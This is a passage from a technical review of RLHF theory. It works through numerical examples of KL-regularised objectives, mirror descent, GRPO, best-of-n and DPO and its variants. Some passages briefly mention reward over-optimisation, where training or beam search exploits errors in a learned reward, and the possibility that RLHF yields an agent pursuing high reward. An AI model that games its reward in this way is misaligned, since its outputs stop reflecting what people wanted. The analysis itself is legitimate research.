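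Korbak and colleagues do not count GDC as reinforcement learning because its objective, KL(π* ‖ π), is an average over the target's answers, which no fixed reward averaged over the policy's own answers can reproduce. They note that ordinary supervised training has the same form, with the training data as the target, and report that GDC performs comparably to KL-regularised training. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues against this divergence because it requires samples from the target, which are intractable to obtain. GDC avoids this by sampling from a model it can run and weighting each answer by the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under that model. The weights become unreliable when few samples resemble what the target would produce.

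The first half of the argument is now less convincing, since developers have trained reasoning models successfully without a KL term. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected reward, but proposes dividing each reward by the policy's current probability of reaching that outcome. Rare successes then count for more, and training no longer needs the KL term to prevent collapse. Korbak and colleagues could answer that maximising a reward that depends on the policy is not reward maximisation in the usual sense.

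GDC may also be closer to reinforcement learning than the argument requires. Like RLHF, it samples answers, scores them, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, uses this similarity to borrow a technique from reinforcement learning that makes GDC's updates less noisy. The thesis also shows that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching, which means bringing a model close to a chosen distribution. This supports the Bayesian description but doesn't show that reward maximisation contributes nothing.

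To define its target, GDC also needs a function that scores texts. So even if the double dissociation succeeds, it removes the maximisation but keeps the reward as part of the definition of what people want.

More recent evidence favours the alternative divergences where answers are either right or wrong. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) used the starting model with its incorrect answers filtered out as the target, and approached it with a family of divergences between the two orders of KL. On proofs in the formal language Lean, this method did better than all earlier methods on coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts. Much of this support comes from one circle of researchers, since Dymetman co-authored both this paper and GDC, and Korbak has worked with him.

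### Conditioning a predictive model

The Bayesian result interested AI safety researchers because of what it might imply about trained models. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) proposes using a pretrained language model as a predictor and steering it by conditioning, which means asking what text would appear if some condition held. A prompt is the simplest condition. The paper's "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that RLHF also produces a predictor, with a condition selected by the reward. If the hypothesis holds, developers can look for a reward that selects a safe condition. But if training has produced an agent that pursues high reward, changing the condition may not help.

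Hubinger and colleagues call the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. They think the KL penalty supports it because, in theory, the penalty makes the trained model a Bayesian update of the pretrained one. Some rewards then correspond to a clear condition. For example, a reward of 1 when an image contains a cat and 0 when it does not corresponds to the condition that there is a cat. Strictly, this holds only as β approaches zero. Dymetman proves that in this limit the exact solution becomes the starting model restricted to correct outputs. With β = 1, training would raise the odds of a cat image by a factor of only 2.7.

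Other rewards are harder to interpret. If people reward images they find beautiful, the model might be conditioned on the world being more beautiful, or on someone trying to please these particular raters. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. With β = 1, exp(r) is that probability, and the update is fully Bayesian.

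### A likelihood that someone has to choose

Most RLHF rewards do not come from such estimates. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the likelihood is how probable the observed data would be under each hypothesis, but in RLHF nobody observes that O = 1. The labellers only say which of two answers they prefer, and the developer decides how to get from those choices to exp(r/β).

That decision has a basis when β = 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(2) ≈ 7.39 is both the factor by which the odds of C over A increase and the odds that a labeller prefers C to A. The posterior odds are then the prior odds multiplied by the preference odds. Setting β to 0.5 squares the factor, as if two independent labellers had given the same verdict, but the preference data don't determine how many times to count that verdict. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view gives limited guidance on such settings.

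Using the exponential of the reward is also a choice. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) multiplies the reference probabilities by the reward itself. With the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, this would give A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4, so the same prior and scores would produce a different posterior.

### Where training ends up

Even with an agreed target, training may not reach it. Suppose a verifiable reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference model answers a given problem correctly with probability A. Under the exact solution, this probability becomes

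A exp(1/β) / [A exp(1/β) + 1 − A]

which is higher than A whenever the reference model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The exact solution therefore never does worse than the reference model, however many attempts it gets. Dymetman cites several studies in which trained models did better on a first attempt but worse over many attempts, sometimes worse than the model they started from. Where those runs included a KL penalty, the policy cannot have reached the posterior.

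Hubinger and colleagues had already identified lost variety as a departure from the theory and attributed it to the direction of the divergence. A real network often cannot match the posterior exactly, and minimising KL(π ‖ π*) may then favour a poor compromise. Dymetman gives an example with five answers, three of them correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in nearly their original proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. For any β below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher on the KL-regularised objective, even though the exact solution at β ≈ 0.064 is almost identical to the starting model with its wrong answers removed.

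This is a constructed case, but *ARMOR* (2026) describes a similar pattern in trained language models. It tracked both directions of the divergence from the reference model and found that policies could concentrate on a few shortcuts with little increase in KL(π ‖ π_ref). KL(π_ref ‖ π), which grows when a policy drops outputs the reference model would produce, rose much higher.

Korbak and colleagues also admit that their account does not explain a regularity that Anthropic researchers found in 2022: during RLHF, expected reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π ‖ π_ref). The formula for the exact solution takes them part of the way. If σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model and β is large, the gain in expected reward is about σ²/β and the KL divergence about σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

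gain in reward ≈ σ √(2 KL(π* ‖ π_ref))

In the three-answer example, σ is 0.67, and at β = 1 the formula predicts a gain of 0.52, close to the true value of 0.56. But the formula relates exact solutions for different values of β, whereas the Anthropic researchers followed policies through training. The relation would also hold during training if a partly trained policy resembled the exact solution for some larger β. The Bayesian reading gives no reason to expect this resemblance, because it specifies only the policy training should end with.

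## Reward as a weight in repeated policy improvement

A more modest account of the reward starts from a single round of training. The policy generates some answers, the reward determines which of them become more likely, and the next round begins from the changed policy. This account does not require a target distribution to be specified in advance. It describes how the policy changes during training, which the Bayesian reading does not specify. In an ideal case, the policy moves through the exact solutions for smaller and smaller β.

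### One step and many steps

Suppose that each round restrains the policy to π_t, the policy that began the round, instead of to the original reference model. The next policy then maximises

E[r(y)] − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_t)

where η is the step size, and a larger η allows a bigger move. This is the KL-regularised objective with π_t in place of π_ref and 1/η in place of β, so the earlier derivation gives its solution:

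π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(ηr(y))

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling to add up to 1. Optimisation theorists call this update mirror descent. A second step multiplies by exp(ηr) again, which gives π_0(y) exp(2ηr(y)) before rescaling, and after T steps with the same reward

π_T(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp(ηT r(y))

If training starts from the reference model, stopping after T steps gives exactly the same policy, π_T, as penalising KL from the reference model with β = 1/(ηT) and training to convergence. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*.

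The example with answers A, B and C confirms this. With η = 0.5, each step multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 1.65 and 2.72 and rescales them.

| Steps | Matching β | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 |

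Two steps give the earlier solution for β = 1, and four give the solution for β = 0.5. If each step is ideal, a partly trained policy is therefore the exact solution for some larger β. This condition is required for the square-root relation between reward and KL divergence to hold during training.

The process does not stop by itself, and C's probability approaches 1 as the steps continue. A penalty towards the reference model prevents this. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) gives the closed form for a step restrained to both policies. With a single answer and a fixed reward, it becomes

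π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(βη) π_t(y)^(1−βη) exp(ηr(y))

With β = 1 and η = 0.5, the total multiplier on the reward is 0.5 after one step, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three, and approaches 1 with further steps. The policy therefore converges to the exact solution for β = 1 instead of overshooting it.

The reward may also change between steps, as when developers retrain the reward model on new comparisons. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) analyzes this case for a model of images and text trained on easy, medium and hard examples in turn. If each stage reaches its optimum and then becomes the reference for the next, the rewards add up, and the final policy is proportional to π_0 exp((r₁ + r₂ + r₃)/β).

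### Policy gradients, baselines and GRPO

Nobody can multiply the probabilities of a language model one answer at a time. Training changes the network's weights, and each change affects many answers at once. Policy-gradient methods look for the direction in which a small change of weights raises the expected reward fastest. Since ∇π = π ∇log π,

∇E[r] = Σ_y r(y) ∇π(y) = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)]

The last expression is an average over the policy's own answers, so sampling can estimate it. For each sampled answer, the algorithm finds the change in weights that would make the answer more likely, multiplies that change by the reward, and averages the results. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992, does only this. The reward enters only as a multiplier, so training needs no information about how the reward model reached its score or how a different answer would have scored.

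The estimate is noisy, and a baseline makes it less so. Subtracting any number b that does not depend on the answer leaves the average gradient unchanged, because

E[b ∇log π(y)] = b ∇Σ_y π(y) = b ∇1 = 0

A common choice for b is the policy's expected reward on the prompt. The difference r − b is then the advantage, which measures how much better an answer is than the policy's average. At the start of the three-answer example, the expected reward is 0.5 and the advantages of A, B and C are −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Adding 100 to every reward would leave these advantages unchanged, but REINFORCE without a baseline would then increase the probability of every sampled answer with a weight of 100 or more. The added 100 has no effect on average, but in a small batch it would swamp the differences between answers.

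PPO usually trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the baseline. It also reuses each batch of answers for several updates. PPO clips its objective so that moving the probability of a sampled token by more than a set fraction brings no further gain. Clipping keeps the new policy near the old one, as the KL term does in the ideal step.

GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, needs no critic. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm computes each advantage from the group:

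advantage of answer i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If one of four answers earns 1 for being correct and the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. A score of 7 makes an answer more likely if the others in its group scored 6, and less likely if they scored 8. When all the answers score the same, the group doesn't change the policy, apart from the effect of any KL penalty.

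GRPO therefore discards both the zero point of the reward, as comparisons do, and the overall size of the gaps between scores. In the ideal step, doubling every gap doubles the effect on log-probabilities, but in GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the doubling. The strength of the step depends on how widely scores vary on each prompt, so no single β describes the resulting policy.

### Gradient steps and ideal steps

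The equivalence between stopping early and penalising KL holds for ideal steps. Gradient steps can take a different path, even when the algorithm knows the gradient exactly. Consider the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable number per answer and probabilities proportional to the exponentials of those numbers. The gradient for answer y is then

π(y) (r(y) − E[r])

The factor π(y) weakens the push on rare answers. At the start of the three-answer example, B and C both get a push of 0.15, although C's advantage is three times as large. The ideal step, by contrast, changes each answer's log-probability by ηr plus a constant shared by all answers, however rare the answer is.

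A small gradient step can make the best answer less likely. Suppose that answers A, B and C have probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 0.9 and 1. The step raises B's probability so much that C's falls, even though C has the highest reward. The expected reward still rises, so a developer who monitors only that number would not notice the problem.

Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. They construct a problem in which the starting model finds a best answer within six attempts on average, and prove that REINFORCE needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with 1/√ε to come within ε of the best possible reward. Adding a KL penalty towards the starting model does not help. The penalty must be weak for the policy to improve much, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back strongly only after it has almost stopped producing the best answer.

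The remedy is to reset the reference to the latest policy at intervals and apply a strong penalty between resets, so that each round approximates one ideal step. If every round's approximation is close enough, the policy keeps at least half of the starting model's probability of a best answer on most prompts. For simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with such resets, the number of gradient steps grows at most as a power of 1/ε. The guarantee assumes that both the reward and the logarithm of the policy's unscaled probabilities are linear in fixed features, which is far simpler than training a whole network. The failure case was also constructed, and the proof does not show how often such failures occur in practice.

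Some experimental evidence supports this. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares reference resets with a schedule that keeps the original reference and uses β/i in round i. If every round reached its optimum, the two procedures would produce identical policies. The schedule did better than a fixed β, and resets did better than both. The paper's explanation is that resets keep the policy close to the region where the reward model proved reliable in the previous round. That explanation concerns errors in the reward, but coverage collapse can happen even with a perfect reward, and the comparison does not separate the effects of the two.

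### Filtering and best-of-n

Developers can take a similar step without reinforcement learning. They sample answers from the policy, keep the good ones, and fine-tune on them as if they were demonstrations. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* that fine-tuning on answers drawn from a distribution q, with weight w(y) on answer y, fits the distribution proportional to q(y) w(y). Sampling from the current policy with w = exp(ηr) gives the ideal step. Filtering uses a weight of 1 for answers with rewards above a threshold and 0 for the rest, as in ReST, which alternates between generating answers and training on the best of them.

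The choice of weight affects the resulting policy. In the three-answer example, keeping every answer with a reward of at least 1 removes A and leaves B and C with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. C is still only a third as likely as B because the filter gives both the same weight, and repeating the filter with the same threshold changes nothing. On the KL-regularised objective with β = 1, this policy scores 0.33, compared with 0.77 for the exact solution and 0.50 for the reference model, so by this measure filtering is worse than no training. With β = 0.5, the filtered policy scores 0.79 and the reference model still scores 0.50. Whether filtering improves on the reference model therefore depends on how strongly the objective penalises moving away from it.

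When filtering is done only once, neither different weights nor further passes over the data can supply an answer that was not sampled. An answer that the policy writes 1% of the time will be missing from 100 samples in about 37% of cases. Shu and colleagues identify fresh sampling from the improved policy as what this procedure also needs, and show that repeating the weighted fit with each new policy as the reference is mirror descent. They report gains from fresh samples on Qwen models, but ran the experiments only once.

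Best-of-n fits the same pattern, with a weight that depends only on rank. Let F(y) be the share of the policy's answers that score no higher than y. Answer y wins if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, so without ties its probability under best-of-n is

n F(y)^(n−1) π(y)

The weight is n F(y)^(n−1), and the KL divergence from the original policy is the average logarithm of this weight over the winners. The winner's F is the largest of n numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of that largest number averages −1/n. So

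KL = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

Ties can only lower the true value, so the formula is an upper bound for language models. It gives 0.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at n = 4 and about 1.8 at n = 16. In the three-answer example with n = 4, where ties are common, the actual value is 0.52.

Doubling n adds less than 0.7 nats, so moving the policy far with best-of-n alone takes many samples. Repeating best-of-n takes fewer if the policy learns to imitate the selected answers after each round. Once the policy matches best-of-4, the best of four of its answers is as good as the best of 16 from the original policy. In the example, with perfect imitation, C's probability rises from 10% to 34% after one round and to 81% after two.

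*DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) turns the ideal step directly into a training method. For a fixed set of candidate answers, the method subtracts the average reward under the policy's current probabilities from each answer's reward, then multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of the result. It then trains the policy to match the rescaled distribution. Subtracting the average leaves the target unchanged, for the same reason that adding 100 to every reward would.

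The test was small, using a model with 410 million parameters and two candidates per prompt. It measured how often the trained policy gave the preferred answer the higher score. Averaged over three runs, DDO-RM reached 56.0% and DPO 52.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that DDO-RM used a reward model and DPO did not, and that the fairer comparison would be with PPO using the same reward model. They also warn that badly calibrated scores can do more damage in DDO-RM than in a method that uses only the order of answers.

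### The same reward with different policies

If the reward is a weight on the current policy's answers, its usefulness should depend on that policy as well as on the reward's accuracy. In the ideal step with a small η, the expected reward rises by about η times the variance of the reward under the current policy. A reward that gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write therefore barely changes the policy, even if it ranks those answers perfectly.

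*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for policy gradients on language models. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. The paper also shows that, for simple policies with one number per answer, training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slow, while training with a reward that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly can be fast, as long as that reward gives one good answer a much higher score than all the others.

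To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with a policy-gradient method that uses a baseline but no critic. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward in place of human judgement. They trained five more reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, with between 0% and 100% of each model's comparisons drawn from the policy's own answers. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale so that the variance would reflect how well a reward separated this policy's answers.

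| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, all comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned, no comparisons from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For about the first two passes through the data, training on a learned reward worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

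These correlations rest on a few rewards, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, so the negative correlation for accuracy should not be generalised. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and sometimes began to fall, a case of over-optimisation. A reward's variance affects how fast the policy changes, and its accuracy affects whether those changes improve the policy.

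A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama families. The best reward model depended on the starting policy. The least accurate reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score without a matching rise in the true reward.

Best-of-n should behave differently because it uses only the order of the answers. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for it. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) test both uses in *RewardBench 2*. In most of the benchmark's tasks, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They scored 113 reward models on the benchmark and then used each to choose among 16 answers from a single 8-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 3. The benchmark scores correlated with the quality of the chosen answers at 0.87.

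The benchmark predicted results much less well for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 of the reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 over nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 brought PPO to about the DPO level, so greater accuracy in that range made little difference. But results dropped sharply when the reward model had been built from a different line of models than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts than PPO used. Some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy.

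An earlier benchmark paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found a negative correlation between top reward models' scores on the first RewardBench and results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a good reward model's recipe to their own policy instead of downloading the finished model. Their experiment does not establish why a mismatch hurts. A reward model from another line might separate the policy's answers too weakly, as Razin and colleagues' theory would suggest, or it might score them wrongly.

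### Where the weight comes from

A critic can accept all of this and still object that calling the reward a weight avoids the main question. The update π_t exp(ηr) works for any r, so rewarding spelling mistakes would produce misspelt text. Whatever makes people prefer the trained policy must therefore come from the weights, and every new answer needs one. In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage, the reward model alone supplied these weights.

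Defenders of the weight view can agree that judgement has to come from somewhere but deny that it must come from one lasting object. Each step uses only the differences in reward between answers that the current policy wrote. A person, a unit test or another model could supply these differences, and the source could change from round to round. The final policy would then be the exact solution for the sum of all the rewards, a function that nobody had trained or tested. An ideal step can also be inverted in the same way as the exact solution, so everything the step used about the reward can be recovered from the policies before and after it.

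The reply is convincing about the mathematics but less so about cost. When a program can check each answer, developers may not need a learned reward. For open-ended answers, having people judge every sample is too expensive, so a learned model is the obvious substitute. Even so, the model only has to rank the current policy's answers roughly correctly, not assess quality in general, and developers may have to retrain it after the policy changes.

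## Training on preferences without a separate reward model

A learned reward model gets all its information about people's preferences from comparisons, and the policy could learn from the same comparisons directly. This would make training simpler. PPO usually uses four networks (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic) and samples answers throughout training. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and it trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues argue that this simplification loses nothing, because DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF.

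### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. The second is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference between two rewards:

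P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( β log[π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] )

This formula predicts human choices from the best policy and the reference model alone. DPO puts the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown π*, and adjusts its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss on one comparison is

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

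This is the loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's output. It requires only the probabilities of two existing answers under two models. Since training does not sample any new answers, ordinary gradient descent is enough.

In the three-answer example, suppose that labellers choose B over A 73% of the time, C over B 73% and C over A 88%. With β = 1, the average loss is lowest when the implicit reward rises by 1 from A to B and by 1 from B to C. This happens only at the exact solution, with probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. DPO reaches that solution without anyone writing down the rewards 0, 1 and 2. The implicit rewards differ from these only by a constant, log Z ≈ 0.77, and adding it recovers the original values.

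Rafailov and colleagues prove this in general. Among all the rewards that predict the same choices, exactly one makes Z(x) equal to 1 for every prompt, and that reward is the implicit reward of some policy. Implicit rewards can therefore represent any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can express. The proof assumes that the reference model gives every answer some probability. In their survey of these methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note that the implicit reward is undefined for answers the reference model cannot produce and poorly calibrated for those it almost never produces.

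### The effect of one comparison

Write r̂ for the implicit reward. A training step on one comparison moves the policy's weights in the direction

β σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) [∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)]

The term in square brackets pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the other answer down. The factor σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) is the probability that the implicit reward currently gives to the wrong choice. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and the factor is 0.5. It is 0.12 when the preferred answer's implicit reward is 2 points higher than the other's, and 0.88 when it is 2 points lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this factor the model's text could degenerate.

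The DPO experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's beat them about 57% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the figures were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. In another task, writing positive film reviews, a classifier supplied the true reward. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the reference model, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Faults in a learned reward can't explain PPO's lower reward in that case, so PPO must have optimised badly.

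In the blog post *RLHF without RL* (2024), Panchenko welcomes DPO but calls its original experiments not very convincing because they were small. In *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course, Lambert recalls that many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF with open-source software, and that most "aligned" models had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. Researchers needed until about the autumn of 2023 to find the data and settings that made DPO work. Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 followed, the latter with up to 70 billion parameters.

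### When the two routes must agree

Two training procedures can share an objective and still end with different policies. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, fitting a reward and then optimising a policy against it gives the same result as fitting the policy to the comparisons. The paper's first equivalence result, Theorem 2.2, leaves out the reference model and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The theorem assumes that every stage of training finds its exact optimum, and that the functions the reward model can express are exactly the functions log π(y|x) that the policy network can produce.

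The reason is short. If the two classes match, the best-fitting reward is log π̂(y|x) for some policy π̂, and π̂ is also the policy that the direct route selects. The reinforcement learning stage then maximises

E[log π̂(y|x)] + entropy of π = −KL(π ‖ π̂)

which is highest when π = π̂. All that work returns the policy that the reward already encoded.

Theorem 2.3 restores the reference model and shows that the two-stage route gives the same policy as DPO. It also assumes realisability, meaning that the network can produce whichever of all conceivable policies fit the comparisons best, with and without the reference model. Neither theorem requires many comparisons or comparisons that cover the range of possible answers, and anything the data leave undetermined is undetermined on both routes.

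The assumption that the reward model and policy classes match is plausible, since developers often build both from the same network. But a reward model assigns one number to a complete answer, while a policy's score is a sum over tokens. Also, no real training run finds an exact optimum. Swamy and colleagues began by observing that two-stage training often does better in practice.

### Where new information could come from

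A more general argument doesn't depend on the form of the loss. Let H stand for people's preferences, D for the recorded comparisons and R for the reward model. If R depends on H only through D, the data-processing inequality of information theory gives

I(H; R) ≤ I(H; D)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Fitting a reward model can lose information about people's preferences but cannot add any. Sampling answers doesn't help either, as Swamy and colleagues point out, because the policy writes the samples and the reward model scores them.

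*RLHF without RL* reaches the same conclusion by tracing the data through the pipeline. A reinforcement learning agent ordinarily gets new information from an external environment. In RLHF, the environment is the policy itself, and the labellers' rankings are the only information that was not already in the language model. Panchenko describes RLHF as at best a contextual bandit, a single-step decision problem, and finds it unsurprising that supervised learning can replace it.

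The inequality is correct, but it limits the information in the data and does not determine how much of it training extracts. Similarly, a theorem adds no information to its axioms, but proving it still takes work. In practice, the two routes may also start from different information. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used prompts without labels, which DPO does not use. A reward model that starts from a larger or different pretrained network adds what that network learned. The argument also does not apply when labellers keep judging new answers or a program checks them, because each verdict adds information from outside. Panchenko makes a similar exception for tool use and robotics, where there is a real environment to learn from.

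### The reward that remains in the policy

DPO keeps a reward function but does not use a separate network to represent it. The DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, extend this to single tokens. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the total reward to expect from taking an action a in a situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Here s is the text so far and a is the next token. With a KL penalty, which Q* counts along with the reward, the best policy is

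π*(a|s) = exp( [Q*(s,a) − V*(s)] / β )

where V*(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q*(s,a)/β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A language model computes its probabilities in the same way, by exponentiating its raw outputs (the logits) and dividing by their total. Its logits, multiplied by β, are therefore the optimal Q-function for some reward. This holds for every language model, including one that has never trained on preferences, so it is no evidence that training has worked. What DPO does is change the logits until the corresponding reward fits the comparisons.

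The implicit reward of a single token is

β log[π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

where s′ is the text with the new token added. If the reward comes only at the end of the answer, r(s,a) is zero for every earlier token, and the score measures how much each token improves the answer's prospects. Over a whole answer the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus V* at the prompt, which is β log Z(x). For unfinished text, V* is β times the quantity V(h) that would make it possible to sample from the Bayesian posterior one token at a time. A perfectly trained DPO policy would have that quantity built in.

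To see whether real training comes close, the researchers took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and inserted a false salary and a false job level. The token scores of a 2.8-billion-parameter DPO model identified both errors and changed little elsewhere. This is one chosen example, with no error rate.

A test of search is more informative. Under the exact solution, the most probable answer is the one with the highest value of r + β log π_ref. In the three-answer example with β = 1, that is B, at −0.20 against −0.30 for C. Searching for probable text under a DPO policy therefore means searching for high reward, adjusted for the text's probability under the reference model. Beam search does this by keeping the most probable partial answers at each step. *From r to Q* reports win rates 10–15% higher when beam search keeps five partial answers than when it keeps one. With more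 than five, the answers became far longer and the win rates fell, which the paper describes as a sign of over-optimisation. The search exploited errors in a learned score even without a separate reward model.

### Removing the reference model and the implicit reward

The implicit reward still depends on the reference model. *SimPO* (2024), short for simple preference optimization, drops it and scores an answer of |y| tokens by its average log-probability per token:

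s(x,y) = (β/|y|) log π(y|x)

loss = −log σ( s(x,y_w) − s(x,y_l) − γ )

The margin γ > 0 encourages a clear gap between the two answers. Every extra token lowers an answer's total probability, so long answers would start at a disadvantage without dividing by length.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains the motive for SimPO. Under DPO, one answer can have a higher implicit reward than another even when the policy is more likely to generate the other. This happens in the three-answer example at β = 1, where C has the highest implicit reward but B is the most probable answer. SimPO instead trains on the probabilities the policy uses to generate answers.

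The drawback is that SimPO's objective omits the starting model. If A, B and C are single tokens, β = 1 and γ = 0, the same comparisons give SimPO probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, whatever the reference model was. This is the exact solution for a reference model that gives all three answers equal probability. The starting model affects the result only because training begins there. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that SimPO leaves a policy freer to drift or collapse, and estimates that it saves 70–140 gigabytes of memory for a model with 70 billion parameters. A footnote in the SimPO paper notes that DPO could use as little memory if developers ran the reference model separately, though this is not standard practice. The paper also reports that SimPO consistently outperformed existing methods.

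Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, object to the implicit reward itself. If the reference model is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others, a good method would preserve the ideal answers and improve the rest. They prove that no loss in a broad family, which includes DPO and its squared-loss variant IPO, can do both, because any such loss that improves the policy on the poor prompts must make it worse on the prompts where the reference model was ideal.

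An example with two answers, A and B, shows the cause. Suppose people prefer B to A 73% of the time, and the reference model already matches the ideal policy, which writes B 73% of the time. A policy equal to the reference model gives both answers an implicit reward of zero, so DPO predicts that people prefer each answer half the time. DPO can lower its loss by making B more likely, and with β = 1 it stops when the policy writes B 88% of the time.

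This objection also applies to the two-stage route. The exact solution multiplies the odds of B by the same factor, so a policy trained on a perfect reward would also end at 88%. In Bayesian terms, both routes count people's preferences twice, once in the prior and once as evidence. This double counting matters to someone who wants answers to appear in proportion to their popularity, but much less to someone who wants the better answer as often as possible.

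Hu and colleagues' alternative, EXPO, explicitly penalises departures from human preferences and from the reference model, without deriving the loss from a reward. The loss depends on the true rate at which people prefer each answer, which is unknown, but the recorded comparisons give an unbiased estimate of the loss's gradient. Hu and colleagues report higher win rates than DPO-based methods. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, EXPO's ideal policy can still imply a reward, because a policy that generates answers in proportion to their Bradley–Terry strengths has log-probabilities that are themselves valid rewards.

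### Why preferred answers can become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers being compared, so the preferred answer's probability can fall as long as the other's falls faster. Suppose that labellers compare only A and B in the three-answer example and choose B 73% of the time. With β = 1, DPO's loss is lowest when B is 1.36 times as likely as A. Rounded to two decimal places, probabilities of 0.38, 0.52 and 0.10 for A, B and C satisfy this, but so do 0.08, 0.12 and 0.80, with the same loss. In the second case, B has dropped from its original 0.30, and C, which nobody judged, has taken most of the probability. A reward model trained on these comparisons would have the same problem, since they don't determine C's reward.

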